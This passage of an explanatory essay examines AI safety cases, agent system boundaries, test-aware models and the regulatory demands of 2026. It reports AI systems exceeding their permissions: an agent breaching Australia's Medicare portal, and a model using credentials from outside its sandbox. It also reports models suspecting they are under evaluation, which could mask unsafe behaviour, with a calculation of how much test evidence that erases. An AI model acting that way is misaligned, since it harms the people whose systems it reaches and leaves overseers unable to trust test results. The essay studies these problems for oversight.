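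They also argue that a safety case covering only harms above a billion dollars may leave out a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable person into a dangerous decision. The same fault in training might cause small harms in one product and a catastrophe in another. Whoever sets the threshold decides which faults the developer has to discuss, and no regulator has settled who should set it.

### Doubts about the format

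Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection is similar to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They argue that Greenblatt's complaint applies to the version AI researchers have been using, where the document comes at the end. This answers only part of the complaint, because a team that writes the case from the first day of a project still wants the project to succeed.

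In comments quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer defends safety cases and expects most of their value to come from improving the thinking of the people who write them. He gives the example, from his own work, of faults that may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and the developer tests it on 1,000 tasks. The chance that the tests reveal nothing is

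0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If customers then give the model 10 million tasks, the developer should expect about 1,000 dangerous acts. Someone who has to write down why 1,000 tests are enough would probably notice this, but it is easy to miss when only collecting test results. A statistician could also point it out without a safety case, though. Clymer's account is one researcher's honest testimony, and no experiment compares teams that write such arguments with teams that spend the same time on more tests.

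To reduce bias while keeping the written reasoning, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, with someone assigned to argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave had meant them to replace safety cases. Haddon-Cave did mean the name "risk case" to replace "safety case", but the Ministry's decision is weak evidence against asking a second person to attack the first person's argument, which is similar to how courts have worked for centuries.

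### Where the system ends

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety research community, asks whether the safety case method can get started. Long explains that a safety engineer first draws a boundary around the system, with everything the designer is responsible for inside and the environment outside. Some risks never get addressed if the boundary is too small, and the designer has to answer for things they can't control if it is too big. The engineer then states the operating conditions, and usually considers the intended use and leaves out deliberate attacks.

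Long argues that for highly capable AI these steps lead to the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, a field of theory that seeks a precise account of what an agent is and how its goals and beliefs relate to the world. If that is right, safety engineering depends on this research and can't replace it.

Even for an ordinary coding agent, developers must decide where to draw the system boundary. Suppose the agent writes a small program and leaves it running on a customer's server after finishing its task. A week later, the program deletes some files. The program was not part of the system when the developer drew the boundary, but the system created it. The agent might also rent a server, pass instructions to another company's agent, or persuade an employee to do something. Each of these actions extends what the agent can affect, and the developer can't list them all in advance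 as an engineer can list the parts of a valve.

The BIG argument offers a partial answer by drawing the boundary around the whole system of models, ordinary software and people. This is sensible for the hospital's note summariser, because it can only read notes and produce text. But for an agent with internet access, that system could include almost anything.

A more workable approach is to define the boundary by permission. The developer lists the accounts, networks and files that the agent may use, and counts everything else as outside. This requires no theory of agents, but it adds a claim to the safety case that the agent will stay within its permissions, and that claim needs evidence. The evidence may be easy to get for the note summariser, but for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, showing that the boundary will hold is about as hard as showing that the model will behave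 well.

Long's question is therefore most serious for the most capable systems. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a similar problem by requiring engineers to understand a critical component almost completely, since nobody understands these models that well. Developers can still write useful safety cases for limited products, but they have much less reason to be confident in a case for an agent that is better than they are at finding ways around a barrier.

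### Models that recognise a test

All of these arguments rely on tests, which are useful evidence only if the system behaves the same way when no one is testing it. Engineers rarely need to state this assumption for a mechanical part such as a valve, but there is reason to doubt it for AI. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

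A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may be safe and would have behaved well anyway, or it may be unsafe but careful when watched. Good test results are consistent with both, so the developer can no longer assume that they will carry over to ordinary use.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. Suppose also that it would misbehave 2% of the time when it suspected nothing, and never when it did. Its chance of getting through the other 40 tests without misbehaving is

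0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

A dangerous model would therefore have a 45% chance of a perfect record, compared with about two in a billion if all 1,000 tests had been convincing. The developer ran 1,000 tests but got only as much evidence as 40 convincing ones would give. Even those 40 may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the model could have identified some of them as likely tests without showing it.

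*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said that this made its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In a safety case, this suspicion would be a defeater for the inference from the test results to a claim about the model's behaviour in use.

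Developers could make tests more realistic or examine records of how the model behaves with real customers. Those records give better evidence about use, but they are available only after people have been exposed to the risk.

### The Medicare breach

Real use has already provided some of that evidence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

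Breaking into a government portal was outside the agent's authorised task. In safety case terms, the agent did something its developer had excluded, and the exclusion did not stop it. An agent can go outside its task without anybody asking it to, whereas the fracture tool can read a child's X-ray only if somebody uploads one.

One breach is enough to disprove a claim that the agent always stays within its permissions. Estimating how often agents exceed their permissions would take much better data, including how many tasks they completed without trouble. The minor effects of this breach are also poor evidence of how much damage the next one would do, since that depends on what the agent happens to reach.

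The delay matters as much as the breach because, for about three months, the organisation responsible for the portal could not check what had happened or look for the same weakness elsewhere. An outside reviewer reading a safety case for OpenAI's agents that summer would have lacked a highly relevant fact, as regulators did when Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### What governments and companies now ask for

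By December 2026, developers of frontier models faced several sets of demands, some for an argument, some for disclosure and some for a completed procedure. These demands differ greatly in who can check the result.

| Demand | What the developer has to produce | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | An argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, with evidence | The European Commission's AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
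| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of its safety framework, intended uses and risk assessments | Anyone can read what it publishes; the state can investigate and sue |
| United Kingdom | Nothing comparable in law yet | The AI Security Institute, where a company gives it access |
| OpenAI's own guidelines | An argument, which then goes through a fixed procedure | Its leaders and safety committee, and auditors it admits |

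The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to asking for a safety case. Companies that sign it use it to show compliance with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Before releasing such a model, a company must send the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, including how much safety margin there is. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and update the report if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined the justification.

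The code's requirement that companies state what their safety argument depends on is unusually good. A company that writes "our argument depends on the model being unable to find unknown software flaws" has told the regulator what to watch for. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the quality of the check depends on the AI Office having staff who can judge a justification by its quality rather than its length. The public may see only a summary.

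California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. With each new model, a developer must publish the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as on a model card. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

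Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify what they say. They see it as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules, which might lock in bad policies if written too early. This is reasonable when the companies hold most of the expertise, but it also lets a company set itself an easy framework and comply with it perfectly. Disclosure lets outsiders notice and complain, but the law doesn't require the company to convince anyone that its framework is good enough.

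Companies can meet much of what Californian and EU law require with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and systemic risks under the EU's. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Using a single document saves work and reduces the chance that a company tells two regulators different things. However, such a document describes the company's general approach and is not a safety case for any particular model.

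On 18 November, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by specialist AI evaluators, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that auditors may sign off reports without reading them, as QinetiQ did in the Nimrod case.

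The United Kingdom invented the safety case but does not yet require one for frontier models. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the proposed "Manchester Compact" would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. For now, the government's best source of evidence is the AI Security Institute's testing, which produced the 96% figure. Testing can find problems, but it doesn't oblige a company to explain why it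 considers its model safe.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The most detailed demands come from a company, OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

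This moves the argument to an earlier stage, as Feakins and colleagues had asked. Bu Shuqing (2026), of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents the findings in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head or a vice-president of research, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

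The dissent report is effectively a risk case. It gives one person a reason to look for what the authors missed, which is a better defence against confirmation bias than asking the authors to be careful. It would be stronger if the dissenter's pay and promotion did not depend on people who want the run to go ahead. The vetoes have the same weakness, because although three people with a veto are better than one, all three work for a company that is competing to release its next model.

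The guidelines also require a fallback: if someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to carry out a plan for pausing every affected training run. Pausing is a much safer fallback for a training run than for a fleet of driverless cars, because nobody is relying on a half-trained model. But it takes time and money, so a leader may be reluctant to pause an expensive run over a doubt that may turn out to be nothing. To make a pause more likely, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

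Under its guidelines, OpenAI is to publish its findings after a serious incident and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. If the company had followed that rule in June, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach much sooner. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them, so there is no record yet of how they work in a serious incident.

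David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the culture rather than a missing rule, because rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

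Outsiders could check whether the culture lets the procedures work, if they are given access. The guidelines promise OpenAI's safety and security committee access to the safety cases, and auditors enough access to verify that the arguments are valid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get continuing access similar to that of employees.

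Within weeks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute and doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Anyone can later check whether OpenAI follows their first recommendation, which is to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company and not to use the dismissals as a reason to give those auditors less access.
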